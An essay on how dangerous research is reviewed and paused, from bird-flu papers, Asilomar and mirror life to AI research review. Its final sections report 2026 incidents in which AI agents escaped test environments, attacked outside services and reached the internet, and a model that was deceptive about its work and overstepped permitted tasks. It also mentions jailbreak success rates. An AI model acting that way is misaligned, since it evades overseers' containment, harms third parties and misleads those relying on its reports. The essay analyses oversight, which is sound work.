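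Nobody could devise a workable way to share the withheld details with only selected laboratories. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories qualified, keep hundreds of recipients from passing the details on, and explain to countries that shared their virus samples why they could not read the results. US export rules were another complication, because they exempt research that scientists publish openly but can apply to technical details that they hold back. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting of largely flu specialists concluded that it would be better to publish the full papers later than redacted ones quickly. By then, flu researchers had voluntarily paused such experiments.

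The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clearer that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board also gave weight to the mutations' usefulness for surveillance and countries' need to share information about flu. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication. The government accepted the board's advice, and the papers appeared in May and June 2012.

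The Dutch government also held that Fouchier needed an export licence under European Union rules to send his manuscript to a journal abroad, because it counted as dual-use technology. Fouchier argued that his work was exempt as basic scientific research, but he applied for the licence under protest and received it in April 2012. The Dutch government could therefore have blocked the paper, while the American board could only advise. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015, which left open whether virologists need the state's permission to publish.

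The board's first recommendation delayed Kawaoka's paper by about four and a half months and Fouchier's by about six. Health laboratories lacked the full published data during that time, though nobody has shown that anyone died as a result. The delay probably gave little protection. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the board's advice became public, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. Other well-equipped flu laboratories could have attempted the work once they knew it was possible. Redaction could not hide that, but it might have made them search longer for the right mutations.

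### When withholding holds

Breit's committee was the most successful of these efforts, and it was helped by the small size of its field. In March 1939 only two groups in the world, in Paris and at Columbia, were doing the neutron experiment. Cryptography had a few dozen active researchers in 1982, most of whom worked with each other. But many physicists might have worked out Morland's eleven lines, even though few countries could have built the bomb.

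Even a small field may fail to withhold results if its members want different things, as Joliot's refusal shows. By June 1940 the American physicists feared a German bomb more than they feared losing credit, and Breit offered to protect their credit as well. Szilard had suggested going further and raising the salaries of young physicists who gave up publishing, since they had not yet made a name for themselves. The cryptography scheme offered authors no such compensation, and many of them distrusted the agency asking them to hold back. In the Progressive case, legal force did not make up for the lack of agreement, because the injunction bound only one magazine and its contributor, and other people could still look for the same information.

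Legitimate users also need a way to obtain results withheld from the public. Breit could mail a sensitive manuscript to the few people working on the problem, most of whom he or his colleagues knew. The flu researchers needed to reach laboratories in many countries with different laws, and the lack of a suitable channel was one reason their work was published in full. A channel that excludes people who need the results also does harm, as the British neglect of carbon suggests.

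Review has to come before the results circulate, and the reviewers must understand them. Breit's committee read papers before the journals printed them, whereas the NSABB gave its advice after Fouchier's talk and the NSA saw manuscripts at the same time as the referees. The reviewers in nuclear physics and cryptography were experts who could recognise a dangerous result. Wallerstein doubted that the cryptography model would work elsewhere, because in most fields the government has no equivalent of the NSA, an agency that uses the science itself and can judge what a single paper would reveal.

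## Whether discussion comes before restriction

Breit's committee, the NSA and the NSABB all examined papers that researchers would otherwise have been free to publish. With an IRB, the default (the rule that applies before anyone has decided) is the opposite, and nobody may begin a study that needs approval until the board grants it. A procedure can allow plenty of discussion before a decision even when its default already stops the work. An investigator can exchange letters with a board for months and has a right to answer a disapproval, but may not enrol any volunteers in the meantime.

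Authors may publish a result until somebody acts to stop them, and that person may or may not listen to them first. The judge in the Progressive case heard both sides before he issued his first order, but the Patent Office imposed secrecy on Davida's encryption device without giving a reason.

### Who pays for delay

Whether research may proceed during discussion determines who is harmed by delay. If a board takes four months to review a cancer trial, the researchers must wait, and so must the patients whom the treatment might have helped. If officials take four months to decide whether to object to a manuscript, the author can publish it in the meantime and expose everyone else to the risk. One side therefore always has a reason to prolong the discussion. An opponent can delay the trial by asking for another round of changes, and a researcher with a risky paper gains time to publish it while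 objectors argue.

The default also determines what happens if the discussion ends in disagreement or never ends. A tied IRB vote leaves the study barred. When Joliot refused in 1939 to join Szilard's plan to withhold papers on fission, the papers came out.

Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, compared the two defaults at a 2025 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Companies can sell most foods without prior approval and withdraw them if a problem appears, whereas an independent body must approve a new drug first. Allowing sales without approval makes it easy for new firms to enter the market, but somebody may get hurt before anyone reacts. Requiring approval reduces that risk, but it slows innovation and favours large companies that have been through the process before. Charo thinks the choice depends on how confident people are initially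 that a product is safe. It should also depend on whether anyone can undo a mistake, because nobody can recall a published genetic sequence the way a shop can recall a bad batch of food.

During a pause, researchers who were free to work until somebody objected must wait until somebody agrees on terms. Those terms need to include criteria for ending the pause. Charo criticised the organisers of a 2015 summit on human genome editing for advising a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus", which they did not define. She considers a moratorium without criteria for ending it a prohibition in disguise. The advice also did not stop He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, from later implanting gene-edited embryos in women.

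### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA and joining pieces from different organisms. They usually copied it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the biochemist Paul Berg became chair of a committee on them.

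The committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such strains did not already carry, or new combinations of resistance. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. For a wider group of experiments, which would put animal DNA into bacteria, the committee asked only for careful thought. It conceded that it was judging potential risk with few data, and that scientists might have to postpone or even abandon worthwhile work. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

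Eleven people proposed a worldwide halt before most of the scientists it affected had a say. Many protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. It probably helped that the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the technique and were giving up their own experiments.

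The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, with about 150 scientists and some lawyers. The participants agreed almost unanimously that every experiment should include adequate containment, both physical, such as sealed laboratories, and biological, such as weakened bacteria that cannot survive outside. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk, so most work could resume under some containment, while a few of the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The National Academy of Sciences' executive committee approved the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) on 20 May, and NIH issued guidelines based on it in 1976.

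Asilomar is the best example of a pause that came before the debate and still helped it. The organisers had promised a meeting from the start, and the pause lasted seven months. But most of those who voted were scientists with a stake in the work, and the organisers kept deliberate misuse off the agenda. Charo recalls that some states and even towns regulated or banned certain research in the 1970s before the federal government did. People who took no part in the conference could still restrict the work where they lived.

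### The flu pauses of 2012 and 2014

On 20 January 2012, a month after the NSABB asked for cuts to the two bird flu papers, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They defended the research and said they wanted time to explain its benefits and to let governments and others discuss it. The disputed viruses already existed, so the halt could only prevent researchers from making new ones.

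The researchers had planned a voluntary pause of 60 days, but it lasted a year. They ended it in January 2013 for countries whose governments had set the terms on which the work could continue. Laboratories with US funding had to wait until February, when the health department issued new rules on funding such experiments.

Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on the NSABB at the time, told the National Academies workshop that the 2011 dispute had concerned one experiment and a few scientists and public health experts. The next pause covered more work. On 17 October 2014, after a summer of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. These researchers could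 argue their case only after the announcement, though NIH later let some projects continue.

The government used the pause to study the question. The National Academies held public meetings in December 2014 and March 2016, and a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, analysed the risks and benefits. In May 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, but the funding pause continued until December 2017, when the health department adopted the P3CO framework. Officials took about as long to turn the advice into rules as the advisers had taken to produce it, and the pause held up researchers' work during both periods.

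The studies also did not settle how dangerous the research was. Imperiale said that estimates of the risk of a pandemic from a laboratory accident remain very uncertain because the data are poor, and nobody can know whether laboratories reported all their accidents. A pause that has to last until experts agree on such an estimate may never end. The NSABB instead identified the experiments that worried it and recommended a procedure for reviewing them. Imperiale concluded from the dispute that reviewers should discuss an experiment before anyone does it, not when the manuscript arrives.

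### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse every such molecule. Nobody has made one, but some scientists wanted to. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards designing, building and safely deploying mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

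In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists warned in *Science* about the risks of mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They argued that these bacteria might evade much of the immune system in people, animals and plants, because immune defences often recognise molecules by their shape. The bacteria might also spread unchecked in the environment, because the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them. Most of the scientists were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

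They recommended against permitting or funding research aimed at making mirror organisms, and said governments should also prevent the production of key components, such as a full mirror genome. They opposed new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs. They offered these recommendations as a starting point for discussion and thought the ability to make mirror organisms was at least a decade away.

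No experiment was close to producing a mirror organism during the discussion that followed, so nobody had to halt one. Scientists could therefore debate the risks with little danger to the public and lose little by waiting. However, knowing about a risk early does not guarantee an early debate. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, scientists had talked informally about the risks for decades before anyone assessed them thoroughly.

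The UK Government Office for Science hosted the first discussion in January 2025, and meetings in Paris and Manchester followed. In July a UNESCO bioethics committee released a draft report recommending a precautionary global moratorium, though Charo pointed out that nobody could enforce it. The National Academies held their public workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 September, with 26 presentations. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit advised by eleven of the warning's authors, had requested the workshop.

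The National Academies reached no conclusion of their own. The proceedings record the views of individual speakers, and these differed about almost everything except the value of mirror molecules:

- Andrew Ellington suggested that making a mirror ribosome, the machinery with which a cell builds proteins, might be a red line because it could open a path to self-replication.
- Nicholas Adams thought natural barriers might limit progress towards a mirror organism.
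- Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing.
- James Smith, who represented the fund, wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence.
- Romy Chakraborty thought it too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

The open debate produced a specific scientific objection. In a letter responding to the article, Derda and others proposed studying whether the immune system recognises mirror versions of glycans, the sugar chains that cover cells. If it does, mirror bacteria would be less dangerous than the warning suggests. A small closed group might have missed this possibility.

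Where to draw the line remained the main dispute. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John Evans and four colleagues, two of whom had signed the warning, feared that a vague rule could forbid any research that might someday help to build mirror bacteria. They noted that all biochemistry yields knowledge of that kind. They proposed points at which scientists would stop and reassess, but did not commit to a particular one. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply in the same publication, accepted that this would suit legitimate researchers but objected that it did not take enough account of people who would build such an organism to cause a catastrophe. The objection is serious because somebody who wants to do harm will not stop at a milestone to consult colleagues, and may benefit from the work done before it.

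Before there was agreement on milestones, the US government adopted a policy in July 2026 under which an attempt to build a mirror organism would almost certainly be ineligible for federal money. Because legislation and treaties take so long, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the government to work on them at the same time as quicker measures. There may be enough time for both, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still put the technology ten to 30 years away in November 2026.

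| Procedure | What stops during discussion | Who is heard | Public or closed | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB review | The proposed study | The investigator and any invited specialists | Usually closed | Weeks to months | Approval, changes or refusal |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two types of experiment, voluntarily | Mostly scientists, some lawyers | By invitation, with reporters present | 7 months | Graded safety rules |
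| H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | Experiments on spread between mammals, voluntarily | Flu researchers, health officials, NSABB | Partly closed | 12 months | Work resumed on governments' terms |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | New federal funding for some work on three kinds of virus | Scientists, security and ethics specialists, the public | Mostly public | 38 months | Case-by-case review under P3CO |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | No experiment close to a mirror organism | Scientists, ethicists, officials | Private analysis, then mostly open debate | Continuing | US funding ban in 2026, debate unfinished |

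### The unilateralist's curse

One argument for discussion before anyone acts is based on probability. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous result. All the members want what is best for the world, but each may misjudge what that is. If they decide separately, the step is taken whenever the most optimistic member favors it, even if all the others are against it.

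Ten researchers might each know of a result that would do more harm than good if published. If each independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly deciding to publish it, the probability that none of them does is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the probability that at least one does is about 0.65. The result can come out even if nobody is reckless or selfish and nine of the ten judge correctly. In general, if *N* people each err with probability *p*, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

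The philosophers derive *p* from the size of people's errors. Suppose publication has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate of it has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a probability of about 0.16 of thinking the value is positive. The probability that at least one person publishes is about 0.5 with four people and 0.58 with five.

If the ten researchers vote and publish only when at least six are in favour, the probability of a mistake falls from 0.65 to about 0.00015, or one in nearly 7,000. This calculation assumes that they err independently, but scientists who trained together and read the same papers probably don't. If all ten always made the same mistake, the probability of publication would be 0.1 with or without a vote. Shared errors therefore reduce both the curse and the benefit of voting, which is a reason to consult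 people from other fields.

People who cannot consult each other can still require a larger estimated benefit before they act. In one version of the model, where good and bad initiatives are equally likely beforehand, someone who knows that one other person could act should go ahead only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54. If three others could act, the threshold rises to about 1. Few people could work out such a threshold for a real decision. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to an existing institution or creating a new procedure for deciding together, as the biologists did in 1974.

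The curse also applies in reverse when any member of a group can block something. If four reviewers in turn can each veto a worthwhile project, and each wrongly does so with probability 0.1, the probability that the project will be blocked is 0.34. The argument against letting one optimist publish therefore also applies to letting one pessimist forbid publication. It supports joint decisions, but not adding committees that each have their own veto.

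Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise an awkward objection from history, that many people we now admire acted against the wishes of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones. They also suggest widening the vote beyond those able to act, since the public might have supported Ellsberg.

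The objection is stronger for political secrets than for methods of making weapons. Citizens who read a leaked document can debate it and change a policy, but they cannot eliminate a pathogen by voting. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse when an action is irreversible. In such cases, the argument for consulting others first still holds despite the historical examples.

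### When discussion spreads the hazard

People cannot judge a dangerous method without learning something about it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may itself be the step in dispute. In that case, the unilateralist's curse counts against wide consultation, because each additional person might leak the method. If each has a 2% chance of leaking it, consulting 50 people gives a 64% chance of at least one leak.

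The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had to decide whether to publicize the threat. They published a long technical report with their article. In their rationale for releasing it, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*, they accept that publicity is not always the best response to a threat, but give two reasons for it in this case. First, well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody warned them, and might even enable the bacteria to eat ordinary glucose to make them easier to grow. Second, anyone hoping to succeed within a decade would need many skilled people and a large budget, so the report gave malicious readers little that they could use soon, while making funders and scientists less likely to help them unwittingly.

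These reasons are convincing for a technology that is at least a decade away and that respectable laboratories were already pursuing, but they would not justify publishing a sequence that one competent team could turn into a virus next month. They also depend on what happens later, because readers will still remember the idea after the technical barriers have fallen. The scientists acknowledged this and wanted controls on mirror genomes and other components while the barriers were still high.

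There are several compromises between silence and open debate. A small panel can examine the details in private, as Breit's reviewers did by mail. Researchers can disclose a danger in stages, as the mirror life group did when it marked its draft article confidential, then published it and invited criticism from everyone else. They can also name the class of work that worries them without giving a method, as Berg's committee did when it described two types of experiment to avoid. The NSABB had a similar plan for the flu papers, but it failed because there was no channel for sharing the details. Naming a class of work warns careful scientists but also informs careless or malicious ones, so it works best when the idea is already familiar and the hard part is carrying it out.

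Critics of closed panels object that outsiders can't check them. Staff at The Progressive believed that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Outsiders also could do little to check Osterholm's complaint about the NSABB's second meeting on the flu papers. In the forum discussion of mirror bacteria, one commenter welcomed finally having a public example, because secrecy about biological threats had made it hard for outsiders to tell how serious those threats were.

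A closed panel can answer part of this criticism by publishing its members' names, the number of cases it considers and, once the danger has passed, its reasons. But this does not help an author who thinks the panel has made a mistake and wants outside experts to say so now, because those experts would need to see the work the panel is withholding.

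## The review AI research already gets

A team can usually start training a language model on public text without asking anyone outside its organisation. Three kinds of institution do review some AI research. Universities review studies that involve people, conferences review finished papers, and the companies that build the most capable models decide which ones to release. These companies have also recently begun to halt some of their own training runs.

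### What a university board sees

IRBs normally don't review the training of a model because it involves no human subjects. The people who wrote the training text rarely count as subjects, since the Common Rule covers information about them only if it is private and identifiable. A university team could train a model to break into computers, and its IRB would have no reason to read the plan.

Few papers mention a review board. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) cites a survey by Santy and others, who found that 0.8% of papers on language processing referred to IRB review. Many of the rest had no direct contact with people. But some AI research depends on crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling sentences for a model to learn from. In a second survey, by Shmueli and others, 10% of the papers accepted at three major conferences used crowdsourcing. Only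 17% of those mentioned what the workers earned, and fewer still mentioned an IRB. It is often unclear whether crowdworkers are human subjects under the US definition, because their work may give researchers no data about the workers themselves, as when someone labels photographs of dogs.

Boards that do review AI projects look mainly at risks to annotators and other participants, and *Thorny Roses* (2023) notes that they rarely consider wider effects on society. They may also lack the expertise. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) warns that boards may not understand the data, methods or risks of security research, and reports that peer reviewers have raised ethical problems in studies that a board had let through.

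Companies have set up similar committees. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists an ethics review programme at Microsoft Research, dating from 2013, and a review committee at Google DeepMind, dating from 2019.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether language models could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder reported that their bots posted 1,783 comments over four months without the users' knowledge.

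The team compared three kinds of reply. For the first, the model received only the title and text of a post. For the second, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's earlier posts. The third came from a model trained further on comments that had changed people's minds. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, but 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

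This was plainly research on people, and a faculty ethics committee reviewed it beforehand. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the committee's assessments are not legally binding, according to a university spokesperson cited in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The university's Nyfeler told the Washington Post that the researchers themselves were responsible for carrying out the project and publishing the results (Ho, 2025).

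The researchers did not follow the recommendations. They still described the study as approved by the ethics committee, and the university stood by its approval, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Readers would have taken "approved" to mean that the committee was satisfied with the plan.

The forum's users learned of the experiment in April 2025, after it had ended and it was too late to ask for their consent. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the university formally warned the lead researcher and promised a stricter review process. Reddit made legal demands, and the team decided not to publish its results. These consequences may deter other teams, but they did not help the people who had confided in an invented trauma counsellor.

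An IRB that wanted the same changes could have withheld approval until the researchers made them, but it would have had to disregard the risk that propagandists would use the results to make bots more persuasive.

### Stanford's condition on grants

In 2020 Stanford University created a panel, the Ethics and Society Review, to consider the harms to society that IRBs leave out. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Researchers who apply to one of the university's major AI funding programmes describe the risks their project poses to society, and the panel works with them on ways to reduce those risks. The programme does not pay out the grant until they have completed the process. The review therefore takes place before the funded work starts, when the design is still easy to change.

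In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers who had been through the process felt that it had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to submit future projects. These figures are encouraging for a new requirement, but they record opinions of the process and cannot show that the projects became less harmful. The researchers also had a reason to answer favourably, because they might want another grant from the same programme.

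A review panel's feedback may matter more than the form applicants fill in. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that large public funders, including the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation, already ask applicants about the impact of their work. The wording of the question prompts applicants to describe benefits, so they have little incentive to mention harms. In an experiment by Owen and Goldberg, nanoscience researchers had to submit a register of risks with their grant applications, and most concentrated on relatively minor ones such as laboratory safety. Without a panel, applicants seem to list the risks that are easiest to manage, and a panel can at least ask about the others.

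The panel's power depends on grant funding, as does the US ban on DGOF research. Stanford researchers funded from elsewhere can avoid the review, and companies aren't subject to it.

### Review by conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, began asking authors for a statement of their work's broader impact, and the following year it moved such questions to a checklist.

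A conference also needs someone to read the answers. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) compares ways to do this. The ordinary peer reviewers can consider ethics along with the science, but they may lack the expertise, and may not want to spend time examining the code, data or models that come with a paper. Alternatively, they can flag worrying papers for a separate committee with expertise in fields such as privacy, security and philosophy. Fewer people then need thorough training, but the committee never sees a paper that nobody flagged. If the committee finds a problem, the conference can accept the paper on condition that the authors fix it.

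Under either arrangement, the review starts when authors submit a paper, after they have finished the experiment and built any tool it describes. Rejection denies them a publication that may matter to their careers, but they can still post the paper and the tool online. Many AI researchers post a preprint, a version that has not been peer reviewed, before a conference decides.

Some of the most detailed rules come from computer security. Happe and Cito, in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. All six reserve the right to reject a paper that does not comply. Two of them, USENIX Security and IEEE S&P, require a separate ethics section in every paper. USENIX also requires authors to identify who might be affected, weigh harms against benefits, and explain why they went ahead. They must describe how they reduced the harms or list those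 they left unaddressed. Two other conferences cover ethics in one or two sentences. None of the six requires every paper to discuss dual use, although USENIX and ACM CCS expect it in some cases.

Happe and Cito's data show what researchers wrote when few ethics rules applied, but not how often conferences reject papers on ethical grounds, because the papers they studied had already been published.

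### Fifty-four papers on hacking agents

An AI agent uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions. Happe and Cito collected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that presented agents for breaking into computer systems. These agents automate the work of penetration testers, specialists whom companies hire to attack their networks and find weaknesses. Anyone who obtains such an agent can also use it to attack a network without the owner's consent.

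One of the two authors scored each paper on eleven aspects of ethics. Two language models scored the papers independently as a check, and both authors reviewed every disagreement. They found that 31 papers (57%) acknowledged that the work was dual-use, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. To count, the researchers had to have done one of the following:

- reported a newly found vulnerability, or a way around a model's safeguards, to the company responsible;
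- withheld the agent or restricted access to it for security reasons;
- given defenders advice specific to attacks by language models.

Seven of the 31 papers that acknowledged the danger reported a concrete countermeasure, compared with one of the other 23. The difference is large but, in so small a sample, not statistically significant. Another 15 of the 31 offered no countermeasure, not even general advice about securing a network. Precautions during the experiment itself were more common, with 91% of the papers describing at least one measure to stop the agent from doing damage, such as running it on an isolated machine. These measures protect bystanders from an accident during the experiment but not from someone who downloads the agent later.

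Twenty-one of the papers came with code that anyone could download, and another six printed the prompts that directed the agent to attack. In nine papers, researchers got around the safeguards of a commercial model, and none of these papers mentioned telling the model's developer.

These figures cover only what researchers reported, and some may have taken precautions without writing them down. Twenty-three papers did not mention whether their code was available. If all of those teams withheld it for safety, and general advice also counts as a countermeasure, the share of papers with a countermeasure rises to 70%. The assumption about code is generous, since academics often fail to release code for other reasons.

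Preprints in the sample did no worse than peer-reviewed papers on ten of the eleven aspects, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With 35 papers in one group and 19 in the other, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but it found no evidence that peer review made researchers more careful.

Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules and would have broken them. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will be enough, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms. They want conferences to ask what authors have done to prevent misuse and which harms they have accepted. Their proposal seems right, given how many researchers described a danger and then published the code.

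### From GPT-2 to capability thresholds

Companies review their models mainly to decide whether to release them. OpenAI set an early precedent with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first released only a small version. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model that November. The staged release delayed other people's use of the model but did not limit OpenAI's own research.

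GPT-2 had no fixed test to pass. Developers have since written policies that specify in advance which abilities call for which precautions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. The policies typically commit companies to testing models during training, before release, and after release.

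OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could create new ways of causing such harm, and it needs safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

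Below the Critical threshold, then, the framework governs release but not research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, likewise covers released models and only some internal uses. The thresholds also depend on tests of existing models. A biologist applying for a federal grant must forecast whether an experiment could produce a more dangerous germ, but OpenAI can train a model and then measure how dangerous it is.

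### The limits and pauses of 2026

OpenAI first applied the Critical category to a model it released as GPT-6 Astra. In the same months, OpenAI twice stopped parts of its training after agents escaped from their test environments. Much of that training was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The table also includes a delay at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

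| Case | What the company held back | When outsiders learned of it | Stage affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape in July | RL training of models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | 18 August | Research |
| Astra's test results | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | 7 August, the day after the company reached its finding | Research |
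| Astra's cyber functions | Advanced functions, from everyone except selected testers at first | 1 September, before release | Release |
| Escape on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models, until 1 October | 25 September; the restart on 23 October | Research |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | 28 September | Release |
| Anthropic's next model | The start of training, from November to January | 30 November | Research |

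In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its most capable models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The two-week pause appears to have ended before OpenAI told the public about it.

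Astra had no part in the July attack. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it stopped work on the model that did not meet the new controls. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

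OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in further tests the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI still planned to release Astra, but to limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and later extend them to more people working on defence. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one in twelve attempts still got past the model's refusals, OpenAI also relies on separate filters.

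Limits on access were already common by then. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarises an April TIME article about companies restricting who could use their most capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The second escape, on 20 September, tested the new safeguards. A model in training that should have had no internet access exploited a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under a stricter standard the company had described in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts was false. If this alert was among the most serious, they stopped the run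 about two hours late.

During the 11-day pause that followed, OpenAI had its own agents try to escape again. The company said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and that it repaired the weaknesses before resuming training. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had also found vulnerabilities in a pilot review but had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

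OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision stopped a product but not the research, since the company hoped to train the same underlying model further. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was an easier decision than it looks, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work. A model that was useful to customers but dangerous to everyone else would be a harder test of the company's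 standards.

### Who decides, and what they decide

OpenAI's posts from August and September attribute these decisions to the company as a whole. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, gives more detail. A model moves from research in closed environments to practical use by employees and then to public release, with a safety review required before each move. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the review's conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions reach either body.

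Every IRB must include an outsider and exclude members with a conflicting interest from the decision. OpenAI's November account mentions no similar rules, although the company's income depends on releasing models. No outsider had to approve any of the decisions in the table. Whether auditors or legislation could change that depends on enforcement.

The pauses governed research, since they stopped training and not just release. But the reviewers asked whether a training run was secure and whether the model would stay within its instructions, not whether anyone should build a model that can break into well-defended systems. After OpenAI improved its safeguards, it restarted the training and kept Astra's abilities. In biology, this kind of review would fall to a biosafety committee, which checks how a germ is contained and leaves the purpose of the experiment to others.

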